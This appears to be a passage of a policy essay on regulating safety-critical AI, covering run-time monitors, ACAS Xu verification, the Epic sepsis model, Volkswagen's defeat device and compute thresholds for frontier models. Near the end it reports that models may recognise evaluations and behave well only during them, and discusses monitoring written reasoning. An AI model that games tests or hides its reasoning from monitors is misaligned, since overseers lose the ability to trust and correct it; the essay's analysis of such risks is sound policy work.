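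Other standards cover parts of the argument. As Salako and Muhammad explain, ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448 covers dangers when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate, for example when a camera cannot detect a cyclist at dusk. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both to AI, so carmakers no longer have to rely on IEC 61508.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that will make driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and improve road safety overall. The Act sets the required level of safety, which UL 4600 leaves to the developer and the assessor, but it doesn't specify how a company should prove that its cars reach that level.

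The British level is higher than the one in Waymo's analysis, because careful and competent drivers are not drunk or distracted. It is also harder to measure. Waymo says it cannot calculate a local crash rate for unimpaired drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. In some pre-release tests, it instead compares how well its software and a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver each avoid a collision. A similar test could provide evidence for the British standard, but the result would depend on how realistic the model driver is.

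The British wording has an advantage over a crash rate because it also covers bad driving that hurts nobody. For example, a careful and competent driver does not enter a closed construction zone, however good their record on other roads.

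## How developers adapt to each kind of rule

When a rule keeps a technique out of a dangerous function, developers usually look for a related use that the rule allows. They can use a conventional component to control it, finish the learning before the product ships, use AI only to help write ordinary software, or describe the function as advice. Some of these adaptations preserve the protection the rule is meant to provide, while others satisfy only its wording. An outcome rule gives developers less reason to change how they use or describe the technique, but they may try to get around the measurement or the assessor.

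### A conventional component in charge

In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the system most of the time, and a run-time monitor can hand control to a simple backup. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that the complex controller usually performs better than the backup but is not guaranteed to be safe. Engineers first used the architecture to try out new controllers on critical systems and to update controllers already in service. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, traces the architecture to a 2001 article by Lui Sha.

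The design does not depend on machine learning. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex flight controller alongside a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The simpler controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

ASTM, an American standards body, has turned the idea into a standard, F3269, written mainly for drones. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) lets a developer use a "complex function", meaning any component that has not been through accepted aviation assurance such as DO-178C. The developer must surround it with components that have been through such assurance. One checks the incoming sensor data, one monitors the aircraft's behaviour, one can fly a recovery, and a switch connects either the complex function or the recovery to the controls. A developer can therefore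 use a neural network without putting it through the tracing and coverage steps it would fail. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) relies on the architecture to keep any unexpected behaviour that remains in the learned component from affecting safety.

ASTM's first worked example is a system, already in service on F-16 fighters, that stops an aircraft from flying into the ground. The complex function is the pilot, who is licensed but may be disoriented or unconscious. When impact is imminent, an autopilot takes over, rolls the wings level, pulls up, and then gives control back to the pilot.

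The hard part is deciding when to take over. Suppose a learned autopilot is descending at 100 feet per second. The aircraft loses 50 feet in the half second that the monitor and switch need, and another 150 feet during the pull-up, so the takeover must begin at least 200 feet above the ground. At 200 feet per second, it loses 100 feet during the delay and 600 feet during the same pull-up, because the height lost in the pull-up grows with the square of the speed. The limit is then 700 feet. If the developers set a single limit of 200 feet, an aircraft descending at the higher speed would crash even if the monitor detected the danger correctly.

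ASTM also requires developers to work out which situations the monitor can recognise and which the recovery can handle, and to use the system only in situations that meet both conditions. In a narrow canyon, for example, the monitor might detect the approaching ground, but the standard pull-up might fly the aircraft into a wall. Canyons would then be outside the permitted area.

Engineers differ on how thoroughly the backup itself must be verified. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes engineers who thoroughly verify the monitor, the switching logic and the backup. Others make no assumptions about the backup. Their system repeatedly calculates the path the backup would fly, and if the latest path does not end somewhere safe, the system follows the last one that did. This allows a more capable backup but shifts the burden of verification to the program that predicts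 the path.

This route keeps the purpose of the exclusion when a monitor can recognise danger from a few measurements. DO-178C demands traceable code so that people can establish what the software will do, and with this design they can still do so for the part that prevents the accident. Height above the ground is easy to measure. Recognising a child on a railway line is much harder, and a monitor for that would itself need a camera and probably a neural network. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which has Sha among its authors, still treats the limited performance of safety monitors as a major bottleneck. The design also doesn't help much with a protection system, for the reason given under nuclear power.

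### When the failure rates do not multiply

Suppose a learned component fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and its monitor misses one such failure in 10,000. If the monitor's misses are independent of the component's failures and the backup always works, the system fails dangerously 0.001 × 0.0001 times per hour, or once in 10 million hours. That is 10,000 times less often than the component alone, but still 100 times too often for a failure that could destroy an airliner.

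The result depends heavily on both assumptions. The table applies it to a fleet that flies 3 million hours a year.

| Assumption | One system failure in | Failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 1,000 hours | 3,000 |
| Independent monitor, perfect backup | 10 million hours | 0.3 |
| Independent monitor, backup fails in one takeover in 1,000 | About 900,000 hours | About 3 |
| Perfect backup, but 1% of the component's failures also blind the monitor | About 99,000 hours | About 30 |

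In the last row, a shared cause accounts for nearly all the failures. These shared failures contribute 0.001 × 0.01 to the rate, and the rest add a tiny amount. Making the monitor ten times better at catching the other failures would change the total by less than 1%. To get near the figure in the second row, the developers would have to show that shared causes account for no more than about one component failure in 10,000.

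The network and the monitor could fail together for several reasons. They may read the same iced-up sensor, draw power from the same supply, or come from engineers who misunderstood the same requirement. On the 737 MAX, a monitor that read the same faulty sensor as MCAS would also have indicated that the nose was too high. A shared failure could also occur in ASTM's architecture, because one input manager supplies data to both the monitor and the recovery function. The standard therefore requires the input manager to check that measurements are consistent with one another, and it suggests using several monitors with different methods and inputs. These are good precautions, but they don't produce a number for the table.

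The monitor should not rely on the network's own confidence estimates either. *GURU* points out that these get worse when the data change, which is when an independent check is most needed.

To establish even a miss rate of one in 10,000, the developers must show that the monitor catches about 30,000 component failures in a row, according to the formula for failure-free testing. At one failure per 1,000 hours, that many real failures would take 30 million hours to occur, so the developers have to inject artificial failures and argue that these resemble the real ones.

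False alarms limit how sensitive developers can make the monitor. If it checks the aircraft once a second and gives a false alarm once in a million checks, it will take over needlessly about every 278 hours, or more than three times for each real failure. Each takeover is a sudden manoeuvre that carries some risk.

The multiplication also explains why ASTM warns designers in the standard not to use a monitor as a substitute for good design of the complex function. Yet ASTM also presents the freedom to update that function after certification, with little further approval, as an advantage. If an update made the network fail once in 100 hours instead of once in 1,000, the whole system would fail ten times as often, even with the monitor unchanged. Developers who use this freedom should therefore keep measuring how often the monitor intervenes.

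### Learning first and shipping a table

Developers can also run the sophisticated program in the laboratory and install only its outputs. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) works this way. Its version for drones, ACAS Xu, directs the aircraft to turn left or right, gently or sharply, or to do nothing.

The program that finds the answers is an optimiser, which scores every possible action in every situation using a mathematical model of how aircraft move rather than recorded examples. In a simplified case, the penalty might be 1,000 points for a near-collision and 1 point for an alert. If carrying on leads to a near-collision 1% of the time, its expected penalty is 10. If an alert to turn left reduces that chance to 0.1%, the expected penalty is 2, made up of 1 for the alert and 1 for the remaining risk, so turning gets the better score. The optimiser uses these results to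 score the situations one second earlier, and keeps working backwards.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table of 120 million situations with five scores for each. On the aircraft, a short program looks up the nearest situation and picks the action with the best score. Engineers can review the program in the usual way and look up any entry in the table. An entry is still hard to explain on its own, but anyone can rerun the optimiser and check that it gives the same number. An assessor has to judge whether the model of flight is realistic and whether the costs are sensible, and both are written down. This seems to serve most of the purposes of traceability.

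The table took more than 2 gigabytes, but Julian and colleagues thought older certified avionics needed something under about 120 megabytes. Newer computers could easily hold the table, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. The team therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table, which reduced the size to 2.4 megabytes. The difficulty of certifying hardware had pushed developers towards neural networks, whose behaviour is much harder to assure than a table's.

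In 10 million simulated encounters, the original table led to about 1,472 near-collisions, and the first set of small networks led to about 1,846. After the researchers improved the training, the figure fell to 1,451, effectively the same as the table's. The final networks reversed the direction of their advice slightly more often. Julian and colleagues warned that simulations could not guarantee correct behaviour in every situation, and suggested mathematical proof as a next step.

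Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted such a proof for an early set of 45 networks. To make the proof as easy as possible, they assumed that the sensors were perfect, the drone responded instantly to commands, and the other aircraft flew in a straight line. They rounded each situation to a point on a grid. Then they started from every possible near-collision and worked backwards one second at a time to see whether the networks' commands could have led there from a safe distance.

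The search usually found a failure in less than a minute. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the other aircraft's path, and the networks turned it back into that path. Random testing was far less effective. With both aircraft at the same height, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 failures on average, all within a narrower range of speeds. When the aircraft started at different heights, most batches of 1.5 million produced none.

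These results apply to a prototype and do not show that compression introduced the faults, since the original table may have contained some of them. They do show that a system with good average performance can still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened. Bak and Tran could prove the system safe only at restricted speeds, for example when the drone flew at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, or when the drone and the other aircraft flew at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second. Their proofs also covered a version that first rounds its inputs to the grid, which makes the networks behave like a large lookup table again. Rounding may well be the best compromise for a problem with few inputs, since the networks take up little space and an assessor can still check every case.

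### AI as a development tool

Many exclusions apply only to software that runs in service, as the draft guidance on rail software states explicitly. ISO/IEC TR 5469 also has separate usage levels for AI used only in development. Engineers at the gas plant might use a network to analyse recordings of ruptures and find that they nearly always begin with a pressure drop of 2 bar within three seconds while the flow rises. They could then write that pattern as an ordinary rule, trace it to a requirement and test it on either side of the limits, without putting the network into service.

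This still serves the purpose of an exclusion if people check the product as carefully as they would have anyway. DO-178C sensibly requires developers to qualify any tool whose output they rely on without verifying it, which means showing that the tool is dependable enough for that use. Qualifying a language model would raise most of the problems of certifying one, so in practice developers need to verify its output fully.

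The danger is that AI takes over the checking too. Suppose a requirement calls for the valve to close if the pressure is low or the flow is high, and a language model misreads the "or" as "and". If the same model writes the code and the tests, the code will pass despite the mistake, and the tracing and coverage records will show no problem. An engineer who writes the tests from the requirement without seeing the code would probably catch it. Using a different model for the tests helps less than it appears to, since models trained on similar text may misread the same sentence. As AI-written code becomes cheaper, the pressure to automate the checks will grow, and existing rules on independence between people may need to be extended to tools.

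### Calling it advice

The easiest way for developers to adapt is to describe the product differently. They can call an alarm decision support, a controller an adviser, or a critical use in a medicines factory non-critical. Sometimes the new description is accurate. Collins's altitude adviser can do only limited harm because the pilot has time to consider each suggestion and can get a cruising altitude in other ways. In other cases, people keep relying on the software as before.

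Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes and could alert staff when the score was high. Hundreds of hospitals used it as decision support, without FDA clearance. At the time, the FDA had published only draft guidance on which decision-support software it would regulate.

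In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these, about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom staff had not treated promptly.

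Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, much better than the 0.63 the Michigan team found. The area under the curve, the usual measure, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, so a coin toss would give 0.5. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes most of the difference to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified it from billing records and dated it from when clinicians acted, so the model could get credit for predicting what a doctor already suspected. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a less useful definition.

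Results from one hospital system may not hold across the country. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the original model have given values from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. That spread is a reason to test the model before use, because a hospital could not tell from Epic's figures which result it would get.

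Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems and found values of 0.82 to 0.92, better than the original at every site. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

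The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is not regulated as a device if it meets four conditions: it must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information of a kind that doctors ordinarily use, it must support a professional's judgment without replacing it, and it must let that professional review the basis for each recommendation. Sepsis alarms do not qualify for the exemption because they give a specific diagnosis and the doctor has too little time to review it.

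Small differences can move a product across the line, as these pairs of examples from the guidance show.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the image itself |
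| Recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury |

The emphasis on time makes sense. The FDA cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which gets worse when they have to act quickly. They may follow bad advice, or they may do nothing because no alarm has sounded, as could easily happen when the software misses a case of sepsis. A developer could not fix this by replacing the alarm with a ranked list, because the doctor would still have little time.

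The conditions are much weaker on accuracy. A developer should describe its validation results to doctors, but it does not have to show the FDA that the software works. Software with clear explanations and mediocre predictions could therefore stay outside regulation, even when more accurate software is regulated because it analyses an image. The boundary is also somewhat vague. Since January 2026 the FDA has declined to enforce device rules against otherwise qualifying software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate (National Law Review, *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health*, 2026). The guidance contains no test for deciding when there is only one.

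Relabelling software serves a rule's purpose only if the user's job changes too. A regulator could check this by giving real users some wrong recommendations and counting how many they reject in the time they would normally have. If users accept nearly all of them, the software is making the decision, even if the manual describes its role differently.

### Volkswagen and the emissions test

Developers can adapt to outcome rules in a different way, by making a product perform better in tests than in use. Limits on exhaust gases are a typical outcome rule. In 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that recognised the official laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen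 oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The measure failed because every car took the same predictable test, so a manufacturer could build a car that performed well on the test and badly elsewhere. Outside researchers exposed the difference by putting portable measuring equipment in ordinary cars and driving them. European regulators later added road tests for new models.

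Volkswagen's software was ordinary code, and an inspector who had read it might have found the cheating. American law already prohibited such software, but regulators relied mainly on the test result. A learned system could also perform better in tests than in service without anyone intending it, as with the gas valve's network that recognises the sound of the test rig. Testers can reduce this risk by varying the conditions, keeping some tests secret and comparing the results with measurements from service.

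Volkswagen could at least be held responsible for the emissions scandal, which cost it more than €30 billion in fines, repairs and compensation. That gives other large carmakers a strong reason not to try the same thing.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand replaced most of its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code in the early 1990s. The code required walls to keep out water that could damage the building, and the main structure to last at least 50 years, but it let builders choose how. Many put up houses with smooth plaster-like cladding, little or no roof overhang, and frames of untreated timber. Water got in behind the cladding, could not get out, and rotted the frames. In 2009, the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion.

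The required outcome, a 50-year life, was reasonable, but inspectors could not observe it when a house was finished, so they had to approve a prediction. Some inspectors worked for private firms that competed with local councils for the builders' business. When the leaks appeared years later, many of the building companies no longer existed, and owners often sued the council instead.

This was mainly a failure of accountability. An outcome rule gives firms freedom in exchange for responsibility for the results, which does not work if a firm can close before anyone measures them. Requiring insurance that outlasts the builder would have helped, partly because the insurer would have had its own reasons to inspect the walls.

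The performance code was not the only cause. An official standard that gave builders a ready-made way to comply had allowed untreated timber, and architectural fashion contributed too. Vancouver also had a crisis of leaking apartment buildings at about the same time, under a more prescriptive code. When New Zealand reformed the law in 2004, it kept its performance-based approach but tightened the licensing of builders and the supervision of those who approve their work.

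### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the Nimrod, completed the year before the accident. BAE Systems prepared it, a team at the ministry managed the work, and the company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer the government asked to investigate, concluded in his 2009 review that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident.

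Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open and about another 30% unclassified, while giving its customer the impression that the work was complete. The safety case included a fire hazard in the relevant part of the aircraft, but the assessment was wrong. QinetiQ approved the work without checking it properly. He thought almost everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

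The developer of a safety case chooses its claims and evidence, so someone else has to try to prove it wrong. QinetiQ, the adviser, was formally independent but did not act independently. It had little to gain by delaying a project that the customer and main contractor both wanted to finish. UL 4600, a standard for driverless cars, depends on assessors in much the same way, so who hires them matters a great deal, as does whether they can refuse to sign without losing the next contract.

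Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, easier to understand and focused on the main risks. He also called for a stronger, independent regulator of military aircraft, which Britain set up in 2010. Like the other two cases, the Nimrod is famous because it went wrong, so it is weak evidence of how often safety cases fail. Systems with fatal designs can also pass detailed process rules, as the 737 MAX did.

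### Effects on innovation

Most claims about how these rules affect innovation rest on argument rather than data. Decision-support software is a typical case. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, such software generally had to offer several options to stay unregulated. Frier Levitt, an American law firm, reports criticism that this made developers build artificial choice into tools even where medical guidelines pointed to one best treatment. This complaint is plausible, and shows that a rule can change a design without making it safer. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including a senior US senator, said the guidance held back new products, though nobody seems to have counted the products that developers abandoned.

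The FDA accepted much of the criticism in its January 2026 guidance. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) quotes the commissioner's aim to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" and notes that the agency, unusually, did not ask for public comment first. If more products now appear, it will be hard to tell whether the guidance was responsible, because the underlying AI models are also improving quickly.

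Older technologies provide better evidence. In *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003), the economist David Popp studied scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke of power stations. While American rules in effect required new coal plants to install scrubbers, inventors made them cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur. After Congress introduced tradable permits, which rewarded any reduction in emissions, new inventions also made scrubbers remove more sulphur. This supports the usual view that outcome rules encourage improvement in whatever regulators measure. But one-in-a-billion failures are harder to measure than sulphur, which is easy to monitor continuously.

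Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) reports that the first company to seek American approval for a new kind of high-risk medical device waited about seven months (34%) longer than companies that followed with similar devices. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay, but approval became noticeably faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines. A rule that requires only evidence of safety may therefore be hardest on the pioneers it is meant to attract, since they have to work out with the regulator what evidence is acceptable. This is one of the better arguments for detailed standards, provided that they allow the new technique.

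Exclusions can also stimulate research into ways of meeting them. Bak and Tran note that the ACAS Xu networks have inspired a large body of work on verifying neural networks, and one reason people wanted these proofs is that aviation demands certainty. This research is a benefit, but published methods are easier to count than the useful products that developers didn't build because of an exclusion.

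Comparing medical devices with aircraft reveals little about how each kind of rule affects developers. AI is common in medical devices, while neural networks approved for aircraft are still very rare, but most of those devices reached the market by showing similarity to an earlier product, many only assist a radiologist, and hospitals have far more uses for image recognition than cockpits do. A fairer test may become possible when SAE and EUROCAE publish their standard for machine learning. Its first issue will only cover levels up to DAL C, so researchers could compare how applications change on either side of that limit.

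## Category-based rules for frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It has no single job, such as closing a valve, and people can use the same model to write a wedding speech, a court filing or a computer virus. A regulator who wants to exclude a type of frontier model therefore has to choose how to define that type, and could define it by the amount of computing used to build the model, its uses, its design or its capabilities. Existing laws use the amount of computing only to impose extra duties, and they ban only certain uses. Bans on designs and capabilities are still proposals.

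### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Engineers often estimate it as six operations per weight for every token of training text. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion operations, or 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

That is just above the threshold in the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The provider must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider may still sell the model, but must also reduce any serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

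Providers can contest the presumption, as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (Mishcon de Reya) reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters and the quality of the training data.

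California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original training run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York uses the same figure in a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. California also imposes duties above its threshold rather than a ban, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as "structured transparency".

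A compute threshold therefore works a little like a safety integrity level (SIL), because it determines how much a developer has to do. But engineers set a SIL by working out what happens if a function fails, whereas a compute threshold is based only on how much computation was used in training.

### Prohibited uses

The AI Act bans some uses outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Three more provisions began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. They cover AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, negotiator Michael McNamara calls this "an outright ban on AI nudification apps".

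The rule bans apps outright if their only purpose is "nudification". General-purpose image generators needed a different rule, because most people use them for harmless pictures. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) sets out the text that negotiators agreed in May. Companies may not sell a system for making the banned images, or any system that lacks reasonable safety measures to prevent it from making them. The ban also applies to people who use a system to make them.

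The requirement for reasonable safety measures turns part of the ban into a rule about evidence. A regulator can recognise a nudification app from its advertising, but it has to test a general image generator or examine its safeguards to decide whether those safeguards are reasonable. Requiring evidence is probably unavoidable when one product can do thousands of things.

Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants a temporary restriction on another use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposes legal speed limits on AI that helps to build better AI. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), he recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait.

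This is a categorical exclusion, like the draft European rule on medicines manufacturing. It is easy to apply because a developer only has to check the date. But under Anthropic's version, the company itself decides which models advance the frontier and so have to wait.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that a 14-day wait is far too short, and he would stop development altogether. If a company finished a frontier model every three months, the wait would take up about 15% of that time, and the previous model could continue the research during it. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

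### Proposed limits on capability and design

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. More than 100,000 people have signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

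The statement does not specify how anyone would enforce the ban. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, proposed a way to do so in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its draft treaty would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require supervision of runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Anyone with more than about 16 advanced AI chips of the kind used in 2025 would have to place them in monitored data centres.

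The chip limit is so low because it is meant to leave anyone with a small hidden cluster great difficulty in training a banned model. At a realistic 400 trillion operations per second each, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations, enough to train a modest model, but about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at the same time. A driverless taxi is autonomous and good at its job, but it can only drive. A chatbot that only answers questions is general and fairly intelligent, but takes no actions. Aguirre would allow such systems under regulation and prevent developers from combining all three properties at a high level. To enforce this, Aguirre suggests caps of 10<sup>27</sup>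 operations for training and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for running a model.

Aguirre's training cap is 1,000 times higher than MIRI's. Both caps are meant to prevent much the same thing, so the gap is a fair indication of how little anyone knows about how much computing is dangerous.

Other researchers are more concerned with keeping models' reasoning readable. Many models now write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and a developer can check it for signs of a harmful plan. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers could lose this check, for example if they switched to models that do their intermediate reasoning in numbers instead of words. The paper asks developers to consider readability when they decide how to train and release a model, but it does not propose a ban on models that lack it.

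A regulator could turn this into a design rule fairly easily, because an inspector can see whether a model passes text or numbers from one step to the next. It is much harder to tell whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes a limit based on how well a model predicts text. Companies would compare their models by *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model, before any reinforcement learning, predicts text it has not seen. A loss of 0.7, in the usual units, means that the model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 50%. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they reached a particular safety milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring written reasoning.

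| Rule or proposal | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Extra duties |
| California and New York laws | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Extra duties |
| EU nudification ban | A use, or a lack of reasonable safeguards against it | Ban |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14-day wait |
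| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Outperforming all humans at nearly everything | Ban until scientists and the public agree |
| MIRI's draft treaty | More than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Ban |
| Aguirre's proposal | High autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Ban, enforced by compute caps |
| Pachocki's common limits | Loss below an agreed figure | Wait for a safety milestone |

### Designs that the limits would favour

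A ban on highly capable agents would leave room for AI that is intelligent but does not act. Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe one such design, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part of the system would produce theories that explain the available data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. Developers would not train the system to pursue goals in the world.

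Such a system could also act as a run-time monitor for an agent. Before each action, it would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability was above a set limit. This would be useful where a conventional monitor is too simple, as with the child on the railway line. But the monitor would itself be a large learned model, so people would need some other reason to trust its estimates.

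*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, sets out a more demanding programme with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* has to prove that the system will meet the specification, or at least prove an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

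For a network that adjusts the pressure in a gas pipe, the world model would be equations for the flow of gas, the specification might be "pressure never exceeds 60 bar", and the verifier would check every permitted command against the equations. This approach extends formal methods already accepted in aviation. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed a programme of this kind with £59 million, aimed partly at well-defined industrial problems like this one.

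The approach looks much less promising for a general assistant. To prove that a model will never help someone make a biological weapon, engineers would need a mathematical description of biology and of what people might do with advice. A proof also doesn't cover anything the world model leaves out, which is the same gap that allowed MCAS to be approved. Deciding what to prove will remain hard, even though finding proofs may well become easy as AI systems improve at mathematics.

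Neither design has yet produced a system that competes with ordinary frontier models. Limits on agents would give companies a commercial reason to develop these designs, much as the demands of aviation encouraged research on proofs about neural networks.

### The case for drawing lines in advance

A regulator can apply rules about a class of model before anyone gets hurt, which is a large advantage. A developer has to reserve the chips for a large training run months ahead. Pinsent Masons points out that the AI Act relies on this, because under its recitals, providers are expected to know before training ends that they will cross the compute threshold. An inspector could check the compute figure against records of chips and electricity use. By contrast, a rule based on tests of the finished model applies only once the model exists and somebody could steal it.

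Compute limits also don't depend on tests, which are getting harder to trust for frontier models. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating them, and current methods of checking their intentions to get worse. A model that recognises a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards, as Volkswagen's cars did, and more test results would not solve that problem.

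A developer also cannot use a service record to show that a model will avoid the worst outcomes. Waymo could let its cars drive millions of miles because a typical crash injures a few people at most. Even a single loss of human control over AI would be unacceptable, and a long period without one provides little reassurance about the next, more capable model.

These arguments are strong for the most extreme risks but much weaker for ordinary ones, such as wrong medical advice, where developers can count mistakes and fix them.

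### Lines that move

The simplest objection to a compute threshold is that the same number of operations produces a better model each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates: one that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, and two that efficiency improves about threefold or fourfold a year. At those rates, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need only 10<sup>25</sup> in 20 to 27 months, and would fall outside California's definition long before that.

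A small experiment suggests a slower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained combinations of model designs and data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or tenfold about every three and a half years. But their largest runs used a millionth of the EU's compute threshold, and the tests were easy, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

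Progress can also speed up without warning. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss had been falling by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. A fall of 0.1 would have taken about four and a half years at the old rate and takes about eight months at the new one.

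Only part of this is a gain in efficiency. A forum comment, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once and began larger training runs. That seems plausible, and a compute threshold would capture the larger runs but not the better methods. Still, a legislator who had extrapolated from the figures for 2022 to 2025 would have badly misjudged how soon the threshold would need to change.

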